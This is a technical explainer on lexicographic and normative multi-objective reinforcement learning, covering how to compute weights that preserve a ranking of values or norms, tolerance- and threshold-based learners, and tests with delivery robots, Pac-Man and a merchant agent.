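That example is a car on a small grid that can stand still or move up, left or right by up to two squares at a time. Two pedestrians walk anticlockwise around the streets. At each corner they choose at random which of two crossings to take, and at one spot they stop for a step half the time. The values are ranked safety first, then comfort, then achievement. The car gets −10 on safety for hitting a pedestrian and −10 on comfort for driving over a bumpy patch. On achievement, it gets 14 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step.

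The part of the hull with positive weights contained 14 policies. The following are the expected returns of the ethical policy and the policy that pursues only the car's own goal, and their scores under the computed weights.

| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Selfish | 10 | −20 | −7.5 | −9.1 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | |

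If later rewards count in full, these returns fit a selfish car that arrives on its fifth move after crossing two bumpy patches and hitting 0.75 pedestrians on average. The ethical car would take about nine moves and hit nothing. A car trained with Q-learning on the combined reward settled at the ethical policy's returns, as the theorem predicts. The test confirms that a basic learner can find the policy in a small world, but it provides little evidence about larger ones.

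Safety ranks first but has the smallest weight because a weight measures how heavily the reward must count a value before the agent stops giving it up. That depends on what the agent could gain by giving it up and on the units of the reward. If hitting a pedestrian scored −1 instead of −10, the same behaviour would need a safety weight of 5.5, even though safety would be just as important.

An example from the 2023 paper shows this even though the units are the same in every case. An agent must choose one of four actions, which score as follows on three ranked values. The last three columns give the weighted sums for three sets of weights, with the weights in each set listed from the top-ranked value down. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the first two sets, and the third also works.

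| Action | First value | Second value | Third value | 100, 10, 1 | 4, 3, 1 | 0.25, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₃ | 8 | 4 | 3 | 843 | 47 | 9 |
| a₂ | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 | 33 | 1 |
| a₄ | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 | 26 | 8.5 |
| a₁ | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 | 15 | 8.75 |

The actions appear in lexicographic order, and a₃ wins under all three sets of weights. It needs little weight on the top-ranked value to win, because the actions that score better on the other values are only slightly ahead. The last set of weights, though, reverses the order of the remaining three actions, so the one that should rank second ranks last.

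In the car's combined reward, the penalty is 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 for hitting a bumpy patch and 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The car avoids both when it can. But if it ever has to hit one or the other, and the two options are otherwise equal, hitting the pedestrian earns the higher combined reward. The theorem does not rule this out, since the ethical policy never leads the car into such a position from its usual start. A car that is still learning, or one whose wheels slip in a way the model left out, could end up there.

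The designer can fix this easily by raising the safety weight to 5 or 50. No policy is safer than the ethical one, so the ethical policy will still be best. Including every state among the starting states, as in the 2021 algorithm, would also work if the model contains a state that forces a choice between safety and comfort, because the constraints would then require safety to outweigh comfort there. The guarantee covers only the best policy from the listed starting states, so a designer who cares about the second-best policy needs to impose further requirements.

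### What the guarantee costs

Computing the hull takes almost all of the computing time. To measure this time, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used Walkroom, an artificial grid world with one dimension for each objective. Moving along a dimension brings a penalty on its objective, and the agent has to reach a goal while moving as little as possible in the highest-ranked dimensions. The tests covered two to nine objectives and grids of two to nine squares per side. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for a total of 640 runs, on a machine with 12 processor cores.

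Half of the 64 combinations took no more than 10 seconds, while 13 took over 10 hours. For grids with seven squares per side, the average times were:

| Objectives | States | Finding the hull | Choosing the policy and weights | Hull time per 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 s | 0.001 s | 2.4 s |
| 5 | 16,807 | 48.8 s | 0.002 s | 2.9 s |
| 6 | 117,649 | 696 s | 0.005 s | 5.9 s |
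| 7 | 823,543 | 17,272 s | 0.013 s | 21 s |

Going from four objectives to seven makes the computation take about 3,000 times longer. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude that computation time grows exponentially with the number of values. That is true of Walkroom, but each new objective there also adds a dimension to the grid, which multiplies the number of states by seven. From four objectives to seven, the number of states grows 343-fold and the time per state only about ninefold. In most real applications, adding a value would not multiply the number of states by seven. The number of values is therefore probably less of an obstacle than it appears from the total times, although the time per state rises faster with each addition (last column).

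The number of states may be the greater obstacle. The largest Walkroom with three objectives had only 729 states, so the tests did not cover the case a designer is most likely to face, with few values and many states. For example, a delivery robot with a few values and ten norms that each need a memory has about a thousand times as many states as its map alone. For a standard test world with three objectives and almost 700,000 states, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues estimate that the computation would take at most five hours. They base this on the run with seven objectives, so the real time could be much shorter.

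### New environment, new weights

Changing the ranking doesn't change the hull, but changing the environment can. In the two-policy example, a safety weight of 4.01 rules out the hasty policy only while that policy earns 10. After the shortcut opens, the hasty policy scores 20 − 4.01 = 15.99 and the careful one still scores 6, so an agent that maximises the unchanged reward function is now unsafe.

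The weights needed also depend on the size of the ethical rewards. In the 2022 version of the rubbish example, the ethical weight had to exceed 7. In the 2021 version, the reward for using the bin and the penalty for throwing rubbish at someone were ten times larger, and any weight above 0.7 was enough. Reusing a weight from another paper or project would therefore be a mistake.

Two environments can need different weights even when their rewards are identical. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a game in which five agents gather apples and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient gatherers succeed in 85% of attempts and inefficient ones in 15%. The inefficient ones survive only if the others put spare apples in a shared box. The designers want the agents to learn to donate,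 so they combine each agent's own reward with an ethical reward that has a single weight.

| | Two efficient agents out of five | Four efficient agents out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight tried that failed | 2.34 | 1.56 |
| Smallest weight tried that worked | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| Everyone survives with that weight | 100% of runs | 98% of runs |
| Everyone survives with no ethical reward | 10% of runs | 66% of runs |

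This game has far too many states to compute a hull, so Mayoral-Macau and colleagues searched for the weight by testing values. They started with the range from 0 to 10 and repeatedly halved it, each time training agents with the weight in the middle to see whether they behaved ethically enough. They tried a weight of 1.875 on both populations, and it was enough only in the one where four of the five agents were efficient. This is probably because two efficient agents have to give away more apples each than four do, so they need a stronger incentive.

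Even when there is only one ethical weight to set, a designer who uses an approximate learner has a practical reason to look for the smallest weight that works. In theory, the best policy for a single agent is the same for every weight above the threshold, so choosing a very large weight would make the search unnecessary. In the apple game, however, weights of 5 or more noticeably lowered the agents' own returns and only marginally improved their ethical returns. One explanation is that large ethical rewards make it harder to learn from the smaller rewards for gathering apples, so the agents gather less well. Another is that the search accepts agents whose ethical return is merely close to the target, and the last small improvement from larger weights requires the agents to give up a noticeable part of their own returns.

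The weights also depend on how much the agent discounts later rewards, so who trains it can matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting at the crossing reduced the delivery robot's discounted return by 1.39, so an immediate penalty of 1.5 for not waiting would be enough. With a factor of 0.7, waiting reduces the return by 1.75, and the same penalty is too small. An outside developer who chose the lower factor would undo the guarantee without changing the reward. The designer therefore has to fix the discount factor along with the rewards, or compute the weights for every discount factor that developers may use.

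A designer who expects several environments can put the constraints from all of them into one linear program, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do with several starting states. Each constraint still compares a policy that ranks first with one that ranks below it, and there are finitely many constraints, so suitable weights exist by the same reasoning as before. With a single ethical weight, the answer is the largest of the separate minimums, which is 2.5 for the two apple-gathering populations. With several values, taking each value's largest weight separately can fail, because a higher weight on comfort may require a higher weight on safety. The combined program accounts for this, but it needs a hull for every environment, and it doesn't guarantee the ranking in an environment the designer left out.

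## Learn the ranked objectives separately instead of adding them up

Computing weights requires a model of the environment, which a designer often doesn't have. A learner doesn't need weights if it estimates the expected return for each objective separately and applies the ranking whenever it chooses an action. The designer then has to control the learning algorithm as well as the rewards.

### Choose actions by rank

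Ordinary Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. A lexicographic learner stores one such number per objective: Q₁ for the top-ranked, Q₂ for the next, and so on. To choose an action it goes down the ranking:

1. Start with all the actions available in the state.
2. Find the highest Q₁ among them and discard every action that scores lower.
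3. Among the actions left, find the highest Q₂ and discard again.
4. Continue to the last objective and pick at random from whatever remains.

Now and then the agent takes a random action instead, so that it keeps exploring. After each action it receives a reward rᵢ on every objective, arrives in a new state s′, and updates each estimate:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The maximum covers only the actions a′ that pass the filters for the objectives ranked above i.

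Without that restriction, the delivery robot could choose the worse of two equally safe streets. Suppose it could earn 10 for delivery on the High Street by driving in the road, but the safety filter rules that out, and the pavement earns 4. Mill Lane earns 6. With an unrestricted maximum, the robot would expect 10 from the High Street, go there, and collect 4. With the restricted maximum, it expects 4 from the High Street and takes Mill Lane.

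### Why the agent needs a tolerance

A lower-ranked objective affects the choice only when actions tie on the objectives above it, and learned estimates almost never tie exactly. Two equally safe actions might get estimated safety values of −0.02 and −0.01 because of chance events in training, and an exact comparison would then discard one of them. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds a tolerance τ, and at each stage the agent keeps every action whose estimated value is within τ of the best.

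Take the robot's crowded street again, with some noise in the estimates:

| Action | Safety | Comfort | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | −0.02 | −0.10 | 4.1 |
| Squeeze past | −0.01 | −3.00 | 6.9 |
| Drive in the road | −2.03 | −0.04 | 10.1 |

| Tolerance | Left after safety | Left after comfort | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squeeze | Squeeze | Squeeze |
| 0.05 | Queue, squeeze | Queue | Queue |
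| 2.5 | All three | Queue, road | Road |
| 5 | All three | All three | Squeeze or road, at random |

Only the setting in the second row produces the behaviour the designers ranked first. With no tolerance, the robot chooses an action that is 0.01 safer by its estimate but lowers pedestrian comfort by 3. With too much tolerance, it drives in the road.

The tolerance also makes the robot's choices depend on the units of the reward, which a pure ranking avoids. If driving in the road scored about −0.02 on safety instead of −2, a tolerance of 0.05 would let the robot do it. Skalse and colleagues suggest making the tolerance a proportion of the best estimate when the scale of the reward is unknown. But when the best action incurs no penalty, its estimate is close to zero, which makes the tolerance close to zero too.

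They prove that the rule converges to a policy that is best under the ranking if the environment is finite, the rewards are bounded, later rewards are discounted (or every run ends), and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest gap between two actions' true returns on any objective. As printed, this condition includes pairs of actions that tie, which no positive tolerance could satisfy, so it must mean the smallest gap above zero. In the crowded street, that gap is 2, on safety. A designer usually can't know this gap before training.

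For a tolerance of any size there is a weaker guarantee. In the long run, the policy falls short of the best one by at most

τ / (1 − γ)

on each of the top two objectives. The division by 1 − γ is there because the agent may give up τ at every step. With τ = 0.05, the possible loss is 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 5 at a factor of 0.99, so a tolerance that looks negligible for one action can add up to a serious loss of safety.

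No such limit holds for the third objective or those below it. Suppose one action scores 0, 0 and 10 on three objectives and another scores −0.05, 1 and −100. With a tolerance of 0.1, both actions pass the first filter, and the second action wins on the second objective. The agent then loses 110 on the third objective because the tolerance allowed a difference of 0.05 on the first.

### Weights that adjust during training

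The same paper adapts policy-gradient methods, which change a policy's parameters directly instead of estimating the return of each action. For two objectives, let K₁ and K₂ be the policy's current scores. The algorithm improves K₁ first and records the level k₁ that it reaches. It then maximises

K₂ + λ(K₁ − k₁ + τ)

and raises the multiplier λ whenever K₁ drops below k₁ − τ. (In practice both processes run together, the second more slowly.) This is again a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weight by trial and error while it trains.

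In tests on random environments with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. That compares well with the convex hull computation, but the two measures differ. Learning time was measured until the agent's reward settled, without checking that the policy was the best one.

Skalse and colleagues then compared their learners with existing methods for safe reinforcement learning in three environments, each with a task reward and a safety cost. In the first, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost for leaving a safe region. Their lexicographic version of Q-learning with a neural network earned the most reward among the safer agents. In the second, a grid with unsafe squares, a random push moves the agent on one step in ten. The same learner was the safest but earned no reward, probably because almost any route to the goal carried some risk.

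In the third environment, a junction with dense traffic, every method crashed about as often as an agent acting at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often, which Skalse and colleagues call failing gracefully. A designer who ranked safety first might disagree, since an agent shouldn't get better at driving through the junction before it can avoid collisions.

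### Thresholds instead of ties

In an older approach, the designer sets a threshold for how much is enough on every objective except the last, and any score above the threshold counts as equal to it. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to the 1998 paper by Gábor and colleagues. In the earlier choice between the pavement (−0.1 on safety) and the car park (−0.2), the two routes tie on safety if the threshold is −0.25, so the agent chooses the car park for its comfort. If the threshold is −0.15, only the pavement is safe enough.

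A threshold is a fixed requirement, such as arriving within 30 minutes, while a slack is relative to the best the agent could do, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time (both examples are from Tercan and Prabhu). The tolerance in the previous rule is a kind of slack.

Thresholds can select policies that no weighted sum can. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. Either (10, 0) or (0, 10) has a higher weighted sum than (4, 4), whatever the weights. A threshold of 4 on the first objective rules out (0, 10), and maximizing the second objective then selects (4, 4).

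Learning with thresholds is harder because an estimate of future return leaves out what has already happened. Suppose the robot may cause pedestrians at most 3 units of discomfort over a whole journey. It reaches a corner having already caused 2, and the faster route would cause another 2. The estimated future discomfort of 2 is within the limit, so the robot takes the faster route and ends at 4. If it had caused no discomfort before the corner, the faster route would have been the right choice. The best action therefore depends on the past, and the usual method of building each estimate from the estimates one step later no longer works. The designer can add the running total to the state, but this increases the number of states.

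Tercan and Prabhu found that thresholded Q-learning can also fail in a common kind of task, where the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the quality of the route. Earlier researchers had proved that a slack-based method converges, but only for slacks that are generally too small to be useful. Skalse and colleagues' rule also avoids the problem by requiring a very small tolerance, so it doesn't help when the designer wants substantial leeway.

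Tercan and Prabhu propose a policy-gradient method instead. At each step, it finds the highest-ranked objective still below its threshold and the policy change that would improve that objective most. It then adjusts the change to do little or no harm to higher-ranked objectives. A parameter sets how conservative the adjustment is. They also point out that existing constrained-learning methods could solve the same problem by requiring the first threshold alone, then the first two, and so on until no policy can meet them all. This takes at most one run per objective.

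### Agents that put norms first

In two Vienna experiments, a set of norms ranked above the agent's own goal. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, a theorem prover supplied the penalties for breaches. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined the prover with Skalse and colleagues' rule and set the penalty equal to the number of norms breached.

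Both used the game Pac-Man, in which the player wins by eating all the food in a maze and earns 200 extra points for eating a ghost while it is "scared". The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent and count eating a ghost as eating a person, which is not benevolent. The small maze has one ghost and 11 pieces of food. Winning without eating the ghost earns at most 599 points. The 2023 figures are averages over five copies of each agent.

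| Year | Agent | Training games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Score only | 9,000 | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| 2022 | Weighted sum | 9,000 | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| 2022 | Ranked | 9,000 | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| 2022 | Ranked, with forbidden moves removed during play | 9,000 | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |
| 2023 | Score only, table of estimates | 19,000 | 81.8% | 526 | 586 |
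| 2023 | Ranked, table of estimates | 19,000 | 95.5% | 556 | 37 |
| 2023 | Score only, neural network | 19,000 | 94.5% | 735 | 993 |
| 2023 | Ranked, neural network | 19,000 | 95.0% | 545 | 1.2 |

In 2022 the weighted and ranked agents learned the same policy. When Neufeld added a norm permitting Pac-Man to eat the ghost, both went back to behaving exactly like the agent rewarded only for its score.

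Neufeld also proved that the size of the penalty doesn't matter for a ranked learner. If the penalty for every breach is 10 instead of 1, every policy's expected return on the norms is multiplied by 10, so the policies that were best on the norms are still best. With a weighted sum, the designer still has to find a large enough weight.

Schiehl's ranked neural network came close to perfect compliance. Four of the five copies never ate a ghost, and the fifth ate six. But training and testing took about 130 times as long as for the simplest agent, partly because the program called the theorem prover after every action.

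Both methods had problems in a larger maze with two ghosts, where Neufeld replaced the table of estimates with a formula based on a few features of the game. The weighted agent won 91.9% of its games and ate about 34 ghosts in 1,000 games. Like the delivery robot that never leaves its depot, the ranked agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not breach any norm.

Schiehl's neural network won only 3% of its games in the large maze. It ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games, more than the 1,080 eaten by a network without norms. The ranking may not be the cause, because the network without norms won only 17% of its games. Schiehl's neural agents also had no option to stand still, so they could not have behaved as Neufeld's agent did.

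The tolerance may also have affected these results. For the norms, it rose from 0.1 to 1 during training. One breach costs 1, so by the end the filter could have let through a move that eats a ghost, which makes the near-perfect record in the small maze somewhat surprising. Schiehl suspects that the changing tolerance caused a rise in breaches early in training, but breaches then fell while the tolerance kept rising.

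In a last test, Pac-Man stood between two ghosts with no food to win. Under an extra norm, if Pac-Man was not benevolent, it should eat the orange ghost. Given the choice, the ranked agent, which used a table of estimates, stayed put in every game and lost without eating either ghost. When Schiehl forced it to move, it always ate the orange ghost, so it broke one norm instead of two.

### What a single reward can express

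Arguments for separate objectives often cite proofs that a single reward cannot achieve the same result. These proofs are compatible with the Barcelona group's theorem that sufficient weights exist in every finite environment, because the proofs concern a stronger requirement.

Skalse and Abate treat a task as an ordering of all policies. A single reward expresses the task only if it puts every pair of policies in the right order, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. They prove that if no weighted sum of the original rewards does this, no other single reward does either.

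Weighted sums fail for a ranking of two objectives, as the pavement and car park examples showed, because no fixed weight on the first objective is large enough to make every gap on it outweigh the second. Policies that choose actions at random can make that gap as small as one likes. Giving the second objective a weight of zero doesn't help, because the sum then can't break ties on the first. Weighted sums work only when the second objective adds nothing, either because all policies score the same on it or because it orders them exactly as the first does, or exactly in reverse. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for tasks with a threshold, such as delivering as much as possible once safety reaches a set level.

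An appendix to the same paper considers a weaker requirement, that the right policy should score highest. A reward function can then make any policy that always takes the same action in the same state the only best one. The designer gives 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. This has little practical use because the designer must already know the policy, but it shows that what a reward function can achieve depends heavily on which requirement it has to meet.

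| What the single reward has to do in one finite environment | Possible? |
|---|---|
| Make one known policy, without random choices, the only best one | Yes, with −1 for every other action |
| Give the highest score only to policies that are best under a ranking | Yes, with suitable weights |
| Put all policies in the order of the ranking | No, unless the lower objectives add nothing |

Skalse and Abate prefer the strongest demand because a learner rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also correctly compare the policies it does find. This is a good reason to distrust weights that only just work, but a weaker reason to trust a ranked learner, which also acts on unfinished estimates. The agents at the busy junction had the right ordering built into their algorithm and still crashed at the rate expected by chance.

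### When to use which

Weights are better when the designer can model the environment and expects it to stay the same, or when other people will train the agent with their own algorithms. They also suit a designer who wants to try several rankings, because a ranked learner has to train again for each ranking. Its estimates for the lower objectives depend on which actions the higher ones rule out.

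Learning objectives separately makes more sense when there is no model to compute weights from, or when the designer wants "enough" of something, which weights often can't represent. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) similarly say that a weighted sum is simple to implement but may not capture the intended behaviour, while non-linear rules represent people's preferences more accurately but complicate the algorithm. They also note that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most studies use two to four. If preferences are likely to change after training, they recommend learning a set of policies in advance and switching between them.

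Before training a strictly ranked learner, the designer should check that the agent can do its job without any loss on the top objective. If it can't, the agent will do nothing unless the tolerance is large enough. A safety threshold or a moderate weight would let the delivery robot leave its depot, but either one requires the designer to decide how much risk to accept for a delivery.

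## Handle norms that conflict, follow a breach or change

Norms raise problems that a ranking of values does not, because two norms can conflict, breaching one can bring another into force, and a city can suspend one during roadworks. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues gave each norm its own fine, set by trial and error. This is awkward when norms conflict, because the sizes of the fines decide which norm takes priority. Their 2025 method, the ordered normative restraining bolt, lets the designer rank the norms and computes the fines from that ranking, using an adapted version of the Barcelona group's algorithm. According to AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), the work won an award at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

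### One objective for each norm

Neufeld and colleagues start from the enlarged environment, in which an automaton for each norm detects breaches. Let Bᵢ be 1 at a step where the agent breaches norm i, and 0 at every other step. With R as the reward for the agent's own goal, the reward vector is

(−B₁, −B₂, …, −B_N, R)

If the norms have weights r₁, …, r_N and the own goal has weight 1, the weighted sum is

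R − r₁B₁ − r₂B₂ − … − r_N B_N

This is the same reward as in 2024, with the weights serving as fines. But the learner now keeps a separate estimate for each entry, so the designer can compare policies norm by norm.

A policy is maximally compliant if, from every state, it has the highest possible expected return on every norm at once. Since the return on a norm is the negative of the discounted number of breaches, such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of breaches of each norm. This minimum can be above zero. For example, if the delivery robot has to leave a depot that opens onto a forbidden cycle lane, it must commit at least one breach per trip.

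A maximally compliant policy exists if every state offers at least one action that is best for all the norms. To state this exactly, let Aᵢ(s) be the set of actions in state s with the highest expected return on norm i, assuming that the agent does as well as it can on that norm afterwards. The condition is

A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s) ∩ … ∩ A_N(s) ≠ ∅ for every state s

An agent that always picks an action from this shared set is maximally compliant.

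### Dilemmas and the policy that resolves them

In a dilemma, obeying one norm means breaching another. Suppose the robot must deliver medicine before noon, but roadworks have closed the pavement and nobody has granted an exception to the ban on using the cycle lane.

| Action | Missed deadlines | Cycle-lane breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Take the cycle lane | 0 | 1 |
| Wait for the pavement to reopen | 1 | 0 |

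Only taking the cycle lane is best for the deadline, and only waiting is best for the lane norm, so no action is best for both and the condition fails. It fails even if the robot could easily have avoided the closed street, because the definition covers every state.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore have the designer put the norms in a total order, though they note that some partial orders would also work. They define a prioritised compliance policy by elimination. The first step keeps only the policies that minimise the expected, discounted breaches of the top norm from every state. From those, the second step keeps the ones that minimise breaches of the second norm in the same way, and so on. In a finite environment, at least one policy always remains, because discarding the actions that are not best for the top norm leaves at least one action in every state, and the smaller environment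 has its own best policy for the second norm.

If the deadline ranks first, the robot takes the cycle lane when it needs to. The lane norm still determines which policy is best among those that are equally good on the deadline, so the robot returns to the pavement once it can do so without being late. If the designer switched off the lane norm instead, the robot could stay in the cycle lane longer than necessary.

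In an earlier method, from *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), Kasenberg and Scheutz gave each norm a weight instead of a rank. Scheutz and Little explain in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that when norms are inconsistent, the method minimises the total weight of the violated ones. This suspends the smallest subset of norms for the shortest time. With weights, several minor norms can together outweigh a major one, which a strict ranking rules out.

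A strict ranking also ignores circumstances. Neufeld's 2023 dissertation opens with Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which the robot Speedy has to fetch selenium on Mercury. Obeying orders ranks above self-protection, but the order was weak and Speedy was expensive to build, so the two laws balance and the robot circles the deposit endlessly. Under a prioritised policy, Speedy would fetch the selenium even if the order were trivial and the robot were certain to be destroyed, because the robot's cost cannot make a lower norm outweigh a higher one.

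### What the policy minimises

Because the count is discounted, a prioritised policy may not have the fewest breaches. With a discount factor of 0.9, a breach now counts as 1 and a breach seven steps later counts as 0.48. Two breaches at that later step count as 0.96, so a policy that leads to them ranks above one that leads to a single breach now.

Discounting also gives the agent a reason to postpone a breach it can't avoid. Waiting one step reduces the count from 1 to 0.9, and under a strict ranking this small gain outweighs every lower-ranked norm and the agent's own goal. The robot with the medicine would wait beside the cycle lane until the last moment that still let it arrive before noon.

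Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether later violations should count as less wrong. They consider two alternatives, but planning over a fixed number of steps would be similarly short-sighted, and averaging violations over an endless run would make any temporary violation irrelevant. If every run ends, as the merchant's runs do, a designer can set the discount factor to 1, which removes the advantage of delaying a violation. But the same factor then applies to the agent's own goal.

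The count is also an average over chance events, so even a slightly higher risk of breaching the top norm outweighs guaranteed breaches of all the others. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that this can keep a self-driving car in its garage, just as it kept the delivery robot in its depot.

### How the ranking becomes a set of fines

The designer computes the hull, sorts its policies by the ranked norms, and takes the first as π\*. The linear program is then

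minimise r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

subject to

w · V(π\*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π on the hull, from every state

rᵢ > 0 for every norm i

where w = (r₁, …, r_N, 1), V(π) is the list of expected returns, and ε is a small positive number.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues minimised the weighted score of the best policy, which works badly when the rewards are penalties. The best possible return on a norm is then 0, so Neufeld and colleagues minimised the sum of the penalties instead.

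The agent's own goal keeps weight 1, as in the Barcelona program, so the task rewards stay unchanged and the fines are in the same units. The designer attaches the computed fines to the violation specifications and trains the agent with ordinary Q-learning. The own goal always ranks last here, whereas the Barcelona group allows it any position except first. The formal definition ranks only the norms, but if two hull policies tie on all of them, the designer has to choose the one that is better on the own goal. Otherwise the program has no solution, because any fines would lower both policies' totals equally and the chosen policy would still score worse.

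Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under the computed fines is a prioritised compliance policy. Their proof sets the margin ε to 0, but the guarantee requires a positive margin, since otherwise a policy with more breaches could tie for the highest score. Policies that act identically from some state onwards have equal returns there, so no positive margin can separate them. The constraints for each state should therefore cover only policies whose returns differ there.

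In practice, Neufeld and colleagues apply the constraints only to the merchant's single starting state. As with the Barcelona group's car, the ranking might therefore not hold if the merchant ends up in a state the best policy would not have led to.

### Three tests with a merchant

The tests use the merchant from the 2024 paper. When bandits attack it in a dangerous area, the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape.

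| Norms | Fines computed in 2025 | Fines set by hand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset; stay out of dangerous areas | 15.5; 57.5 | 50 for the sunset norm, tested alone |
| Stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, hand over your goods | 2.9; 67.7 | 5; 120 |
| Don't cut wood; from step 15, you may if you are carrying none | 88.1; −88.1 | 100; −100, with the permission in force from the start |

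The first pair of norms is a dilemma, because every route to the market passes through a dangerous area. When only the danger norm applied, the merchant complied fully but never delivered its goods, circling near its home until the run timed out. With the sunset norm ranked first, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second, and reached the market in time. The route through the second area would have brought it more resources.

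The higher-ranked norm has the smaller fine, 15.5 against 57.5. This is probably because the merchant already has a reason to go to the market, to sell its goods, so a small extra penalty for missing sunset is enough to get it past the first area. The danger fine has to outweigh the additional resources beyond the second area. If so, a cautious designer who doubled only the danger fine might keep the merchant at home and cause a breach of the more important norm, so the two fines have to change together.

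The second pair of norms includes a contrary-to-duty obligation, because the duty to hand over goods arises only after the merchant has entered a dangerous area and bandits have attacked it. The merchant could obey both norms by staying at home, so the researchers used a setting that forces it to keep moving towards the market.

The merchant could not avoid the first dangerous area, where it handed over its goods, but it stayed out of the second. The order of the two norms makes no difference, because the merchant can always surrender when attacked and surrendering never requires it to enter another dangerous area. One breach of the danger norm is unavoidable, but obeying the surrender norm doesn't cause it, so this is not a dilemma and a maximally compliant policy exists.

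The danger norm needs a fine of only 2.9 here, compared with 57.5 in the first test. Most of the deterrence comes from the second norm, because a merchant that enters the area must either lose its goods or pay 67.7. A fine computed for one set of norms may therefore be far too small for another.

In the third test, the prohibition on cutting wood applies from the start, but the permission takes effect only after 15 steps. As in 2024, using the permission cancels the fine, so its weight is negative. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second once the permission was in force, and then obeyed the prohibition.

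### Suspend a norm and restore it

Because every norm has its own estimates, the agent can leave a norm out when it chooses an action. Let fᵢ(t) be 1 if norm i is in force at step t and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the action with the highest

Q_R(s, a) + r₁ f₁(t) Q₁(s, a) + … + r_N f_N(t) Q_N(s, a)

where Q_R is the estimate for the agent's own goal and Qᵢ is the estimate for norm i, which is 0 or negative. Setting fᵢ back to 1 restores the norm. If the estimates have not changed in the meantime, this also restores the original behaviour.

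Neufeld and colleagues say that the designer may have to solve the linear program again with the suspended norm's weight at 0. In the second merchant test, for example, a fine of 2.9 would probably be too small to keep the merchant out of the second area if the designer suspended the duty to hand over goods. Solving the program again takes little computation compared with finding the hull. The designer can reuse the hull, which covers all positive weights, including a weight on the suspended norm so small that it only breaks ties.

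This works only for norms that were among the objectives when the designer computed the hull. An entirely new norm requires a new automaton, which usually adds states and makes it necessary to compute a new hull.

### Do the old estimates still hold?

Reusing the estimates has a weakness that the merchant tests do not expose. Each estimate predicts what happens if the agent takes an action and then follows its learned policy, which may no longer be the best one once a norm is suspended.

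Suppose the robot reaches a junction with three possible routes. The cycle lane is forbidden, with a fine of 20, and there is no discounting.

| Route | Delivery | Cycle-lane breaches | Score with the norm | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Street | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Station Road, on the pavement | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Station Road, in the cycle lane | 10 | 1 | −10 | 10 |

While the norm is in force, the robot learns to take the High Street, which has a delivery estimate of 4. Its estimate for turning into Station Road is 2, because its policy would then keep to the pavement. If the city suspends the norm, the robot still takes the High Street, because 4 is higher than 2. If it started on Station Road, it would use the cycle lane, where its estimate is 10, rather than the pavement, where it is 2. But its estimate at the junction does not account for the lane, which has made Station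 Road the better choice.

The old estimates are still correct for the old policy. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) explains how to evaluate a known policy under new weights: multiply its return on each objective by that objective's new weight and add the results. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent that chooses actions using accurate estimates from several old policies does no worse than any of those policies. So when the designer suspends a norm, the robot will do at least as well under the new weights as if it had kept its old policy. It may still fall well short of the best policy, and here it falls short by 6.

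Storing more policies helps. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) describes a method in which the agent evaluates all its stored policies under the new weights and uses them together to choose an action. Suppose the robot also has estimates from a policy that it learned while the lane was open. For each action, the robot uses the higher of the two policies' predicted scores. With the norm suspended, Station Road now scores 10, so the robot turns into it. With the norm in force, the two predictions for Station Road are 2 and −10, so it scores 2 and the robot takes the High Street.

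If the designer has computed the hull, it already includes a best policy for the changed weights. The robot can switch to that policy, which is better than reusing estimates from the old one.

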